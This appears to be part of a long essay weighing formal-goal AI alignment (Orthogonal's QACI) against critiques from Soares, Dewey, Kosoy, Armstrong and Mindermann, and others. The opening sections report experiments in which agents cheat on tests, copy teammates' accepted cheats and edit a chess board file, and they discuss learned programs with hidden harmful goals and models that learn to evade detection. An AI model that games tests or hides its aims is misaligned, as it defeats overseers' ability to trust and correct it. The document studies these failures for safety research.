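An agent's surroundings can also affect whether it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent did. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

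The habit also carried over to new work. Vaid gave agents a fresh problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

All these rates depend on detecting the cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that its counts reflect what its current tools detect and aren't absolute claims about any model. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, planted known loopholes in computer tasks so that a program could reliably recognise when an agent used one. This method avoids the errors of human or AI judges, but it can only count the use of planted loopholes.

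### What the rates mean for formal goals

In the chess experiment, the fault lay at least partly in the goal. If winning means that the stored board shows a win, o3 pursued that goal very effectively. This is good evidence that capable systems will exploit a small error in a formal goal, but weaker evidence for Soares's claim that nobody can make an AI pursue a chosen goal. AISI's results fit his claim better, because the models in its tests had explicit rules and still broke them in roughly one run in ten.

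The gap between models, from 0.8 to 62.8 per cent on the same scenarios, suggests that developers have a good deal of control over ordinary cheating. It doesn't show why the best models behave well. Training that penalises the cheating people notice could produce a model that avoids cheating or one that avoids getting caught. Both would score well on a test that catches every cheat, just as both kinds of CoinRun agent scored well in training.

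Even a low rate of cheating adds up over many runs. If each run carried an independent 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat in 100 runs would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent. Most such cheats would be easy to correct, but people might not be able to correct a machine that pursues one formula permanently, as Orthogonal intends.

There is also some evidence that small cheats lead to worse behaviour. According to InternetUA, an Anthropic study from August 2026 found that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misconduct. Cawley expresses the same worry about higher-stakes settings in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). If this pattern holds generally, a mistake in training can change an AI's behaviour well beyond the task where it occurred.

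Vaid's results may matter most for anyone hoping to install a formula by training. The same model cheated rarely or almost always depending on what its teammates had done, so it is hard to say what goal it had. This fits Leake's earlier argument that the notion of a goal barely applies to language models. The cheating also spread through a shared record without further training, which is a small example of how Soares expects AIs to acquire new abilities. But none of these experiments tried to make an AI maximise anything like QACI or involved a system capable enough to test the sharp left turn.

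### Building a system around the goal

Orthogonal can accept nearly all of this. It plans to design a new kind of system with a definite place for the goal, so every failure to install a goal by training is a reason to try something else. Stockfish, the chess engine in Palisade's experiment, gives a rough idea of the difference. Its programmers wrote in the rules of chess and a search for strong moves. It doesn't edit the file that stores the board, because its search covers only moves on the board.

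But chess is simple and has known rules. A solver for QACI would have to guess the value of a formula that nobody can calculate, and it would probably have to learn to guess well. Learning usually involves a search through many possible programs, so the same problem could arise again inside the solver.

Abram Demski, who also works on agent foundations, set out that problem in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021). He thought people were paying too much attention to illustrations such as the comparison with evolution, and were concluding that their own system was safe because it didn't fit the illustration. He saw the core problem as that nobody has a strong argument for ruling out a learned program with harmful aims of its own. A large enough collection of possible programs will contain some of these, and some will be among the tiny fraction that a powerful search keeps because they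 score very well.

One defence is to prefer short programs, since a program with a hidden goal seems to need extra code for the goal and for planning. Demski replies that nobody knows how to prove that it needs this extra code. A program that predicts a world full of people already has to describe goals and plans, so it may need little extra code to have a goal of its own. It might even be possible to make any harmless program harmful by inserting a short piece of code.

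Preferring fast programs has problems as well. One way to combine the two preferences is to give each program a cost:

cost = length in bits + log₂(running time in steps)

A 100-bit program that runs for about a million steps (2²⁰) gets a penalty of 120, and so does a 110-bit program that runs for about a thousand (2¹⁰). Penalising time more heavily wouldn't reliably exclude dangerous deliberation. A human brain has roughly the same processing power available for each new thing it does, so a limit that lets a program keep producing output can't rule out human-like thought. A harmful program could also do a long calculation a little at a time while it works. Demski gives the example of an AI that controls traffic and has to stay on for more than a few days.

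He also discusses an approach Michael Cohen had proposed that February. The system keeps, say, the 100 best candidate programs, acts only when they all agree, and asks for more feedback when they don't. If at least one of them is harmless and always as accurate as the rest, the harmful ones can stop the system from acting but can't make it act on an answer the harmless one doesn't share. Demski thought other drawbacks made the approach much less appealing.

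Demski proposed defining the problem mathematically and then looking for conditions under which a proof was possible. One option is to treat a betrayal after release as an ordinary prediction error and bound how often such errors occur. Rare errors can still be catastrophic if they come at the worst moment, so he suggested weighting errors by importance. This work would fit well with formal goals, because proving that a system pursues the intended goal requires a mathematical statement of that goal. But Demski was describing a research programme and did not have such a proof.

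### The theory that Soares credits

When Soares surveyed alignment research in 2022, he thought most plans assumed the hard problem away, but he made an exception for a few mathematical theorists supported by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He named Vanessa Kosoy, who proposed PreDCA later that year, and Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction. He thought they had identified poorly understood aspects of thinking. If they succeeded, he expected people to better understand how to aim minds in general, including minds that had gone through a sharp left turn.

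Part of Kosoy's work deals with the problem that an AI is smaller than the world it is in. A textbook ideal reasoner assigns a probability to every complete description of the world, and no machine inside the world has enough memory to do that. Her theory, infra-Bayesianism, allows incomplete hypotheses. An AI could believe that every odd-numbered digit in a sequence will be 1 without assuming anything about the even-numbered ones. Such a theory describes what a realistic agent could be, and someone would need to know that before proving that an agent pursues a given goal.

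Soares also credited Wentworth for looking for a format that different minds' concepts might share. He doubted the central hypothesis, but thought that success would solve a large part of the problem.

Despite his praise, Soares guessed that at the pace of the previous decade, research like Kosoy's and Garrabrant's would need a century to produce enough understanding to align a mind. He estimated that three to six people were doing such work, so a century would amount to 300 to 600 person-years. Fifty people could do that in six to twelve years if research divided neatly, which it rarely does. Soares suggested only that one of the fifty might find an idea that made the rest possible, or that early breakthroughs might lead to others. He considered the problem about as hard as other scientific problems that people have solved, and attributed his pessimism to how few people were working on it.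 His argument supports doing more theoretical work on agents and goals, but not finishing a goal such as QACI first.

### Research that outsiders cannot check

Orthogonal's secrecy makes its answer to Soares hard to assess. In the group's founding announcement, Leake promised "significant caution" about exfohazards (information that becomes dangerous if it spreads) and called publishing in unlisted posts a reasonable default. Leake later wrote that she had unlisted some of her posts because of wide concern that people were careless about such information.

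The caution makes sense because Orthogonal separates work on the goal from work on the solver. A solver that can maximise any formula can maximise a bad one, so anyone who obtained its design could use it to pursue their own goal, such as a company's profits. A goal does nothing without a solver, so Orthogonal can publish it much more safely.

But this secrecy hides the half of the plan that Soares considers harder. Outsiders can't tell whether Orthogonal has a promising design for a solver or only hopes that somebody will find one. The secrecy isn't evidence that the research failed, but nobody can count unseen research in the plan's favour either.

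Orthogonal could reduce this problem without publishing instructions for building a powerful AI. Demski's prospectus gives no such instructions, but it explains what a safe search would have to rule out and why the obvious methods fall short. Orthogonal could similarly publish the conditions its solver has to meet and how to test them. It could also show the sensitive parts to a few reviewers. Leake's announcement already expressed interest in discussing research with MIRI, whose view of the danger she largely shared, but a reviewer who doubted the whole approach would be more useful here.

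## The case that formal theory will not fit the systems being built

Some critics doubt that the kind of theory Soares credits will ever describe the AI systems companies build. They expect advanced AI to come from machine learning, and a theory of ideal agents may explain very little about a trained network.

Daniel Dewey made the most detailed case for this view in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), his assessment of MIRI's research on how to build an agent that reliably pursues its given objectives. At the time, he led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder since renamed Coefficient Giving.

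*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) divides that research into four problems. An agent has to model a world that contains the agent itself, decide sensibly when others can predict its decisions, assign reasonable degrees of confidence to mathematical claims it has no time to prove, and have some basis for trusting a successor more intelligent than itself. QACI needs solutions to most of these problems, since its solver has to guess whether mathematical claims are true and will probably build its own successor.

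Soares and Fallenstein used chess to explain why such theory might matter. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that follows every line of play to its end and works backwards to the best move. No computer can do this for a whole game, but the idea gave programmers something to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equally clear ideal for intelligence in general. They knew that inventions often precede the theory behind them, but thought that some of the theory had to come first when mistakes could kill people.

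### Dewey's assessment

Dewey agreed that some design mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI if nobody could describe its workings well enough to trust it. But he and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write a more detailed case for MIRI's research, and none of their versions persuaded them.

Dewey's first reason for doubt was that he knew of no case where anyone had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it. The closest thing to what MIRI wanted was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which uses the Solomonoff prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told Dewey that AIXI had inspired their work, but he saw no sign that it applied to real systems. If MIRI's theory was going to help with advanced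 AI, he expected early versions to help with existing AI.

Dewey also worried that an AI that approximates an ideal agent may lose the property that made the ideal attractive. For example, Shannon's ideal chess player never throws away a won game, but a program that looks ten moves ahead can do so on the eleventh. Dewey admitted he had gathered no evidence on this point. He added that someone might correctly describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's method and still learn nothing about how the network could fail.

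His other evidence was that few AI researchers had taken an interest. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had five of MIRI's papers reviewed by seven computer science professors, one graduate student and its own technical advisers. It concluded that the research had little potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI compared with other technical work, but called this conclusion "particularly tentative".

Dewey considered whether MIRI's unusual style and its position outside universities could explain the poor reception. He believed something like this had happened in philosophy, where MIRI's work on decision theory had few supporters even though he thought it was very good. But the reviewers had mostly described the AI papers accurately, and some found one paper novel and impressive. Academic researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI promoted, including corrigibility.

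In the discussion of Dewey's assessment, one reader criticised the choice of advisers, saying that all four (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) had a machine learning background or favoured that approach, and so might share a blind spot. Another replied that Christiano had started out on MIRI's approach before moving away from it, and that hardly anyone outside MIRI knew its work better.

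Dewey gave about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. His estimate fell to about 10 per cent when he accounted for other alignment research, so he expected that research to make the theory unnecessary in roughly half the cases where it could help. He still thought 10 per cent was enough to justify funding some work on the theory, partly because few other people would pay for it.

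He preferred instead to train AI systems to reason as people do, or in ways that people approve of, an idea based heavily on Christiano's writing. A very harmful decision would then require a series of steps that humans endorsed. The system could also check with people in unfamiliar situations. Christiano argued that it would not need a perfect understanding of human values, because even a vague one rules out killing the user, and a system whose understanding is roughly right will ask before doing anything drastic.

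### The theorists' replies

Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, had already answered some of the reviewers. One doubted that MIRI's work on logic was relevant, because practical agents would mostly use rules of thumb and only occasionally prove things. Soares replied that if the rules of thumb approximate a method that fails, they will probably fail too. Another reviewer objected that listing every possible proof takes exponential time. Soares answered that earlier ideals were uncomputable, so he read "doubly exponential" mainly as "computable", and he considered that progress.

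He agreed with the reviewers that people would probably not understand the reasoning of the first smarter-than-human systems in any principled way. He thought they really disagreed about how hard it would be to align such systems without that understanding, and about whether basic research could change which kind of AI arrived first. The evidence since then counts against his view on the second question. Machine learning has produced the most capable systems of 2026, and no one has derived a rival design from MIRI's theory.

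When Dewey's assessment came out, Soares added that some small early mistakes are very hard to undo. In the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programmers were still dealing with the resulting security holes decades later. Soares wanted theory that would improve designers' choices, as the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes had done. He did not expect anyone to prove an entire AI safe.

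A reader of Dewey's assessment offered temporal logic as a more modest precedent. Programs that run several processes at once often go wrong when two of them change the same data, or when each waits forever for the other. Computer scientists developed temporal logic to state requirements such as "a process that asks for a resource eventually gets it". It helps engineers avoid this kind of fault, even though it doesn't cover a program's memory use or screen layout.

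This is a good answer to Dewey's demand for a complete description, because a partial theory can be useful. It is a much weaker defence of formal-goal alignment. Orthogonal's plan needs the whole AI system to maximise the intended formula, and a guarantee about one component would not show that the whole system does.

Dewey's preferred alternative has turned out to fit real systems well, since developers train language models on human writing and then on human judgements of their answers. But they also train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, whatever steps led to them, which weakens Dewey's argument that humans would approve of every step. The cheating that AISI measured shows that a system can learn a great deal from people and still break their explicit rules.

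### Whether intelligence has a simple theory

In 2018, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, called the belief that a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence "realism about rationality", and he was sceptical of it. Issa Rice tried to work out what the two sides of this dispute disagreed about in *Plausible cases for HRAD work* (Rice, 2020). Rice found that MIRI's supporters could be hoping for a precise theory to build an agent from, one that predicts how any agent will behave, or just clearer thinking.

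Rohin Shah argued that an imprecise theory supports at most one further layer of work. Physics is exact enough for engineers to build many layers on it, but economics is not. A theory of rationality would have to support two layers, because it would inform machine learning, which would then produce the advanced AI. Shah expected any such theory to be too imprecise for that. A reader of Rice's post objected that knowing the size of a theory's error matters more than how precise the theory is. Engineers can use Newton's physics, which is slightly wrong, because they know how wrong it is in a given case, whereas economists usually don't know this about their models.

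Some of the theorists made weaker claims than the one Shah rejected. Demski said he did not think there was a true rationality "out there in the world". He worked on agent foundations because he was confused about what agents are, and making AI safe seemed fairly hopeless to him while people remained so confused. Yudkowsky expected that any technique useful in a real AI would have a core simple enough to explain in three paragraphs.

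Research on these terms could be worthwhile even if Shah is right, since an imprecise theory is acceptable when the aim is clearer ideas about agency. But it would not be enough for formal goals. Anyone who plans to launch a machine that permanently maximises one formula needs to know exactly what the machine will do with it.

The argument resumed in August 2026, in the discussion of Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), a history of the alignment field. One reader thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those in physics, and that studying human intelligence would be more relevant. Someone, apparently Ngo, replied that people could have said the same about motion, life and mathematical reasoning before Newton, Darwin and Turing. A subject that nobody understands looks messy even if it has a simple theory.

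The historical comparison shows that present confusion is weak evidence against a simple theory, but the comparison is also weak evidence for one, since people remember Newton and forget the many searches for simple laws that failed. The reply includes the concession that some fields have not yielded such theories. In the same discussion, an early contributor to agent foundations, whose idea underlies one of the field's better-known results, saw little connection between the field and the AIs companies are now developing. He considered the field "only" an extremely enjoyable area of mathematics and philosophy.

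### Language models and human values

The success of language models also changed the argument about specifying values. Around 2017 an entry on Arbital, probably by Yudkowsky, described the central problem as finding a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns what people truly value. According to the entry, critics had immediately refuted every formal proposal. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that language models were now fairly close to solving an ordinary version of this problem, because when asked about everyday situations they could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as a typical person. He did not claim that alignment was easy, and he thought inner alignment was probably the hard part.

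MIRI staff replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values. They worried that it would not care about them, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest. Wentworth added that a model's answers to moral questions are not the same as human values, and that an AI which optimised hard for approving answers would kill everyone. He thought the same would happen with answers about corrigibility.

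Suppose a model scores 999 out of 1,000 plans correctly. If an AI searches through a million plans, the model will misjudge about 1,000 of them. The AI chooses the highest-scoring plan, so a single terrible plan that the model scores above every good one is enough to cause a disaster. Maximising a model's score can therefore be dangerous even if the model gives excellent advice. This supports Orthogonal's view that a goal for a very powerful optimiser has to meet a higher standard than human-level judgement.

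But the reply from MIRI's staff also applies to formal goals. If an AI can understand human values without caring about them, it can also understand the QACI formula without caring about it. Barnett's argument makes a formula less necessary for systems that don't optimise very hard, and the reply places most of the remaining difficulty where Soares does.

Developers use ordinary prose to tell their models how to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of that behaviour. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed style guidance because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. It therefore relies increasingly on the model's ability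 to interpret human language, which Orthogonal wanted a formal goal to make unnecessary.

Prose specifications seem to work better as models improve. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that more capable models follow their written specifications more closely, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* gives the properties of language models as a main reason for being less pessimistic than five years earlier, but still estimates that only 10 to 20 per cent of the necessary work is done. This evidence shows that developers can get a lot of useful control without a formula, and supporters of formal goals have not shown as much for their own method. It does not show that a prose specification would hold up in an AI far more capable than its overseers.

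MIRI itself moved away from theory in January 2024, when it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time without an international halt to frontier AI development. MIRI's reason was lack of time, not a conclusion that theory was useless, so the decision doesn't prove Dewey right. Still, theory that arrives too late can't help builders, even if it fits their systems.

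Ngo had by then become much more critical of the work that Dewey preferred. *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026) describes how alignment research based on machine learning helped three leading AI companies advance in the name of safety. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* quotes Ngo accusing the field of giving up clear thinking about advanced AI to conform to the concepts of machine learning. He has a point, because research that fits current systems closely can also make them more capable. This is a reason to value theory that doesn't depend on those systems, but it doesn't make the theory any more applicable to them.

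### Theory for agents that learn

Kosoy's learning-theoretic programme, which includes PreDCA, is the most direct attempt to meet Dewey's objections. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy (2023) starts from AIXI and lists its problems. The first is limited computation. AIXI is uncomputable, and the obvious fix, restricting the running time of the programs it considers, usually gives an agent that is computable but still intractable. Some known methods learn to act well in a feasible time, but they can't represent a world as complicated as the real one, and they assume that no mistake is irreversible.

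Kosoy compares the role of theory in alignment to its role in cryptography. A proof that a code is secure doesn't help somebody who uses their birthday as a password, but people can use it to see which assumptions they have to check. Theory also supplies concepts. An engineer who knows about heat and entropy thinks more clearly about engines, even without calculating anything. Kosoy also thinks experiments alone can't show whether a result will hold for a much larger system of a different design.

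Much of the recent work develops Kosoy's idea of incomplete hypotheses. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of predicting a car's movements without assuming anything about the driver. A stationary car may stay where it is or pull away, but it can't be a kilometre away one second later. The learner predicts a set of possibilities. It makes a mistake if the outcome is outside the set, or if the set includes something the true laws rule out.

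Kosoy proved that, apart from minor factors, the worst-case number of mistakes over N predictions either stays below a fixed limit, grows like the square root of N, or grows in proportion to N. Which of these applies depends on the set of hypotheses the learner starts with.

In another 2025 paper, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy worked out how quickly learners that both predict and act can improve in a very wide range of problems. They did not ask how much computation these learners would need. Kosoy and Pathak took up that question in October 2026, in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*.

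In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward. In the robust version, the true hypothesis gives only a range of possible results for each action, and an adversary may choose any result in the range. Suppose a robot can take a route that always earns between 6 and 8 points, or one that earns between 3 and 12 depending on traffic. The first guarantees 6 and the second only 3, so the best guarantee, V*, is 6. Over T rounds, the learner's regret is how far its expected total reward falls short of that guarantee:

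regret = T × V* − expected total reward

Kosoy and Pathak found a learner whose regret grows roughly like the square root of the number of rounds, and whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Ignoring constants and minor factors, its regret over a million rounds is about 1,000 points, or a thousandth of a point per round. No learner can do fundamentally better in this class of problems.

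The learner keeps a region of the combinations of actions and average results it has learned to expect. It repeats an action that does well even under the worst results in the region, and enlarges the region when the average result falls too far outside. If the learner has little data on an action, the region doesn't yet include that action's bad results, so the learner rates it highly, tries it and observes the results. Each enlargement increases the region's volume by at least a fixed proportion, so the learner needs only a few.

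This answers one of Dewey's doubts, since the guarantee holds even when computation is limited, but only in a very small case. The rewards are linear, the possible actions and results each form a ball, and every round starts afresh, so no action can do permanent damage. Kosoy and Pathak also proved that minor changes, such as giving the set of results flat sides and corners, make the problem NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve a huge family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. They found one case where choosing the best action is easy once the truth is known, but learning the truth is hard.

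The result is also far from covering language models. One hope Kosoy sets out in a funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, is to explain why deep learning generalises as it does, or to find rival algorithms with stronger guarantees. At the time, the group was Kosoy and Alex Appel, and had spent about $400,000 in a year. ALTER, a non-profit that helps administer the group, reported in 2026 that it had funding until roughly the end of 2027.

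AI may speed this research up. Kosoy and Pathak had mostly proved a weaker result, in which regret over T rounds grows like T to the power of two thirds, or about 10,000 points over a million rounds. Working from their notes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved this to the square root of T, or about 1,000 points. Soares's estimate that such theory needed another century assumed a handful of human researchers, so it is probably too long now. Faster proofs would not by themselves close the gap between the theory and the systems that companies deploy.

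### What people can learn from surviving

When people cite language models as evidence, Leake replies that nobody survives to see strong systems. This is an anthropic argument, which is an argument about how the conditions for being an observer affect what observers see. If she is right, the good behaviour of existing systems is no evidence that stronger ones would be safe.

Philosophers disagree about how far such reasoning goes. John Leslie described a prisoner who survives a firing squad of expert marksmen because they all miss. The prisoner could not have observed being shot dead, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Suppose that advanced AI has either a 50 per cent or a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone each year, and that both possibilities seem equally likely at first. The chance of surviving three years is 12.5 per cent in the first case and about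 97 per cent in the second. Treating survival as ordinary evidence lowers the probability of the dangerous case from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent, while the strictest version of Leake's reasoning leaves it at 50 per cent.

The AI agents of 2026 can improve a research mathematician's theorem or break into another company's systems. People are still alive, so whatever the right way to treat survival as evidence, agents of that strength do not inevitably kill everyone. Developers built these agents with machine learning and steer them largely with prose. Leake can reply that they are still weak in her sense and that the next ones may not be. Nobody can rule that out by observing the present agents. But the possibility gives no reason to expect that lethal systems will have a definite place for a goal, or that a theory of ideal agents will describe them any better than it describes language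 models.

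## The case against any fixed goal

Soares and Dewey doubt that anyone can build a machine around a formula for human values, but neither denies that such values exist. Other critics think that no single correct set of human values exists, so even a machine that followed its formula perfectly would be following somebody's arbitrary choice.

### Inferring values from behaviour

Suppose Ben always takes the cake when offered cake or an apple. He could like cake and pick what he likes, dislike cake and pick what he likes least, or have no preferences and take cake out of habit. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that every pattern of behaviour has explanations of all three kinds.

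They describe a person with two parts. The reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's rationality, bias and error. A pair explains the behaviour π if

p(R) = π

Three such pairs fit Ben:

| Reward for cake | Reward for apple | Planner | What Ben takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the highest reward | Cake |
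| −1 | 0 | Picks the lowest reward | Cake |
| 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | Cake |

Watching Ben for longer wouldn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what he would do in every situation, and all three explanations still fit. In fact, any reward function fits, because a planner could ignore it and produce the same behaviour. An AI acting on the second explanation would try to keep Ben away from cake. His protests would fit that explanation, since someone who always acts against their own wishes would also complain when those wishes came true.

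Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour. If the worst mistake would lose Ben 100 points, the AI can't rule out having lost him at least 50.

When explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one, as the Solomonoff prior does, but here that makes things worse. Any pair that reproduces all of Ben's behaviour has to contain about as much information as the behaviour itself, and each of the three crude explanations adds only a few lines of code to that. A realistic account, in which Ben likes cake but eats more of it than he wants to, also has to specify which of his choices are mistakes and how bad they are. Suppose the crude account adds 50 bits to the behaviour and the realistic one adds 10,000. If each extra bit halves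 the weight, the realistic account gets 1/2⁹⁹⁵⁰ of the crude one's weight. Reversing the signs of both the reward function and the planner adds only a few bits, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer a realistic reward function to its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann use evidence from psychology to argue that the realistic account is much longer. They didn't prove it, because nobody has a formal definition of "realistic". In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to give the size of that bias in each case. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the order of the questions can change how someone describes their values. The point about opposite reward functions doesn't depend on any of this.

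Yet people judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions not learned from observation, which they call normative assumptions. They hope a few simple ones, combined with enough data, would settle the rest. Their result therefore shows that somebody has to supply an assumption before a machine can find Ben's preferences, not that Ben has none.

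PreDCA seems the most vulnerable of the formal-goal proposals, because it has to attribute utility functions to people before it can act on those functions. Ku's program examines brains as well as behaviour. This should help, because examining Ben's brain might reveal whether he compares his options and takes the better or the worse one. But someone still has to decide which parts of a brain count as values and which as errors, and Ku wrote her decision into the program.

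QACI avoids the inference, because its formula uses whatever the person would have written. But if the order of questions can change people's stated values, the wording of the opening question could change the goal. The person could ask themselves the question in many wordings and compare the replies, but that would help only if they had a stable way of settling the differences.

### The specification trap

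*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) combines three philosophical problems into an argument against any fixed statement of values. The first is David Hume's observation that facts alone can't establish what anyone ought to do. A human rater may prefer one of an AI's answers because of a deep conviction or because they misread the question, and the recorded preference is the same in both cases.

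The second is value pluralism, which Spizzirri takes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. On this view, values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so there are no correct weights to discover.

Third, an AI changes the world its makers had in mind when they wrote down its values. Suppose developers train an assistant to get explicit approval before it does anything important. Its users come to trust it like a friend and approve things they would otherwise have refused. Nobody needed to distinguish explicit approval from free choice when the two usually went together, but now the assistant gets approval without ensuring that the choice is free.

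Researchers have partial remedies for each problem, but Spizzirri thinks the remedies undermine one another. More data on people's choices will include more of their unresolved conflicts. Keeping several objectives separate postpones weighing them against each other until the AI has to act, and by then the AI's own effects may have changed what the objectives mean. Spizzirri blames "closure", the point at which a specification stops changing in response to what it governs. He accepts closed specifications for limited tools that people monitor, and he doesn't claim to have proved that every closed specification must fail.

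Spizzirri's main targets are reward functions, written principles and learned preferences. A goal defined by reflection is a harder case, because it fixes a procedure and leaves the values to be worked out. He considers this approach when discussing constructivism, the view that rational procedures create moral truths. He replies that philosophers disagree about the right procedure and that facts can't settle the disagreement. He adds that the same procedure may give different results in a world that AI has transformed.

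Hume's point is a weak objection to QACI, because Leake doesn't claim to derive the right values from data. She decides that a person's considered answer should count as the goal. People can dispute that decision, but every plan requires one like it. Spizzirri prefers AIs that develop their values through continuing contact with people, but somebody would still have to decide which of those contacts count as moral learning.

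Pluralism is a bigger problem. Suppose Clara can't say whether a career in law or in music would be better for her, and an extra £1,000 a year in law wouldn't change that. If the two careers were equally good, the extra money should make law the better choice. So if law and music both score 0.7, law with the extra money must score higher, say 0.701, which implies a preference that Clara doesn't have. QACI needs a number for every action. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that rational agents need not have a utility function, and that designers could build AI tools whose preferences are consistent only locally.

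In Clara's case the false precision is harmless, because she would accept either career. It matters much more when people would fight over the outcome. If a formula has to weigh liberty against safety for everyone and no correct weight exists, who gets their way, possibly forever, depends on an arbitrary number.

A changing world is a serious problem for any list of present preferences. Vinding (2018), in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, asks what our ancestors of ten million years ago would have wanted done about space colonisation. They had no view on it, and he thinks people today are in much the same position on alien states of consciousness. Reflection does better than a list, because the person can learn about new possibilities and form preferences about them. But the process then creates some of the preferences it outputs, and a different education might have created others.

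QACI's formula can also stay fixed without determining how people will live, since the person in the imagined weeks could favour a cautious assistant that keeps consulting people as their values develop. Spizzirri's objection to closure doesn't rule out such an assistant, but the formula doesn't require one.

A fixed goal also has an advantage over one that follows current opinion. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, points out that AI systems can change the values by which people judge them. An AI that has to satisfy whatever people currently want could make its job easier by changing what they want, but no AI can change what somebody would have written in a week before it existed. Spizzirri concedes that an open process might drift or be manipulated, and that overseeing one might require fixed standards. He also sees some force in the complaint that open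 specification "is a placeholder for a solution rather than a solution". He has identified a real drawback of fixing a goal, but he hasn't shown that leaving it open would cause fewer problems.

### Principles that cannot all hold

Even one careful person may hold principles that no utility function can satisfy. The best-known result of this kind comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, any method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking that meets a few modest conditions must always follow one person's ranking. The theorem covers only methods that use rankings alone, so it may not apply to coherent extrapolated volition, which also uses how strongly people feel, if that strength can be compared between people.

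Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) sets Arrow's theorem aside and relies on results from population ethics, which compares futures with different numbers of people. A standard kind of example compares three futures, with welfare in arbitrary units and anything above zero making a life worth living:

| Future | Population | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
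| A | 1 billion people at 100 | 100 billion |
| B | The same billion at 100, and 1 trillion more at 1 | 1,100 billion |
| C | All 1.001 trillion at 2 | 2,002 billion |

B seems no worse than A, because nobody loses and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because its total is higher and everyone has an equal share. Yet most people think A, a flourishing world, is better than C, where life is barely worth living. A utility function u would therefore need

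u(B) ≥ u(A), u(C) > u(B) and u(A) > u(C)

Together these imply that u(A) is greater than itself. Eckersley concludes that a system making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense. He suggests leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked, or having the AI spread its confidence over several rankings.

Under the second option, uncertainty cannot fall below a certain level. Every complete ranking of A, B and C contradicts at least one of the three judgements, so their probabilities of being wrong must add up to at least 1. At least one judgement therefore has a chance of one in three or more of being wrong. For a conflict among n judgements, that chance is 1/n or more.

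This doesn't make a reflective goal undefined. After enough thought, the person in QACI might decide that C really is better than A, or that adding people with barely worthwhile lives makes a world worse. The theorem shows that they must give something up, and different people would probably give up different things. Eckersley's alternatives don't remove the choice, because an AI that leaves A and C unranked may still have to bring about one of them. Spizzirri makes the same point about several objectives.

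Großmann includes these conflicts in a wider argument that alignment can't be solved once and for all. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. People would have considered the AI aligned with what they wanted. If transformers later contributed to a disaster, people judging the AI by its results would have to call it misaligned, and nobody knows how many years they should wait before judging. The alternative is to fix the target in advance, but people will disagree about it and change their minds.

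Großmann also argues that general guarantees of alignment are probably unavailable, mostly because of limits on computation, and that alignment wouldn't be enough. Well-behaved systems could still do great harm together, through competition or their effects on institutions. This last argument is weaker against a formula that scores actions by all their consequences, because an ideal maximiser would take the effects on institutions into account. The argument regains its force if several powerful AIs pursue different formulas.

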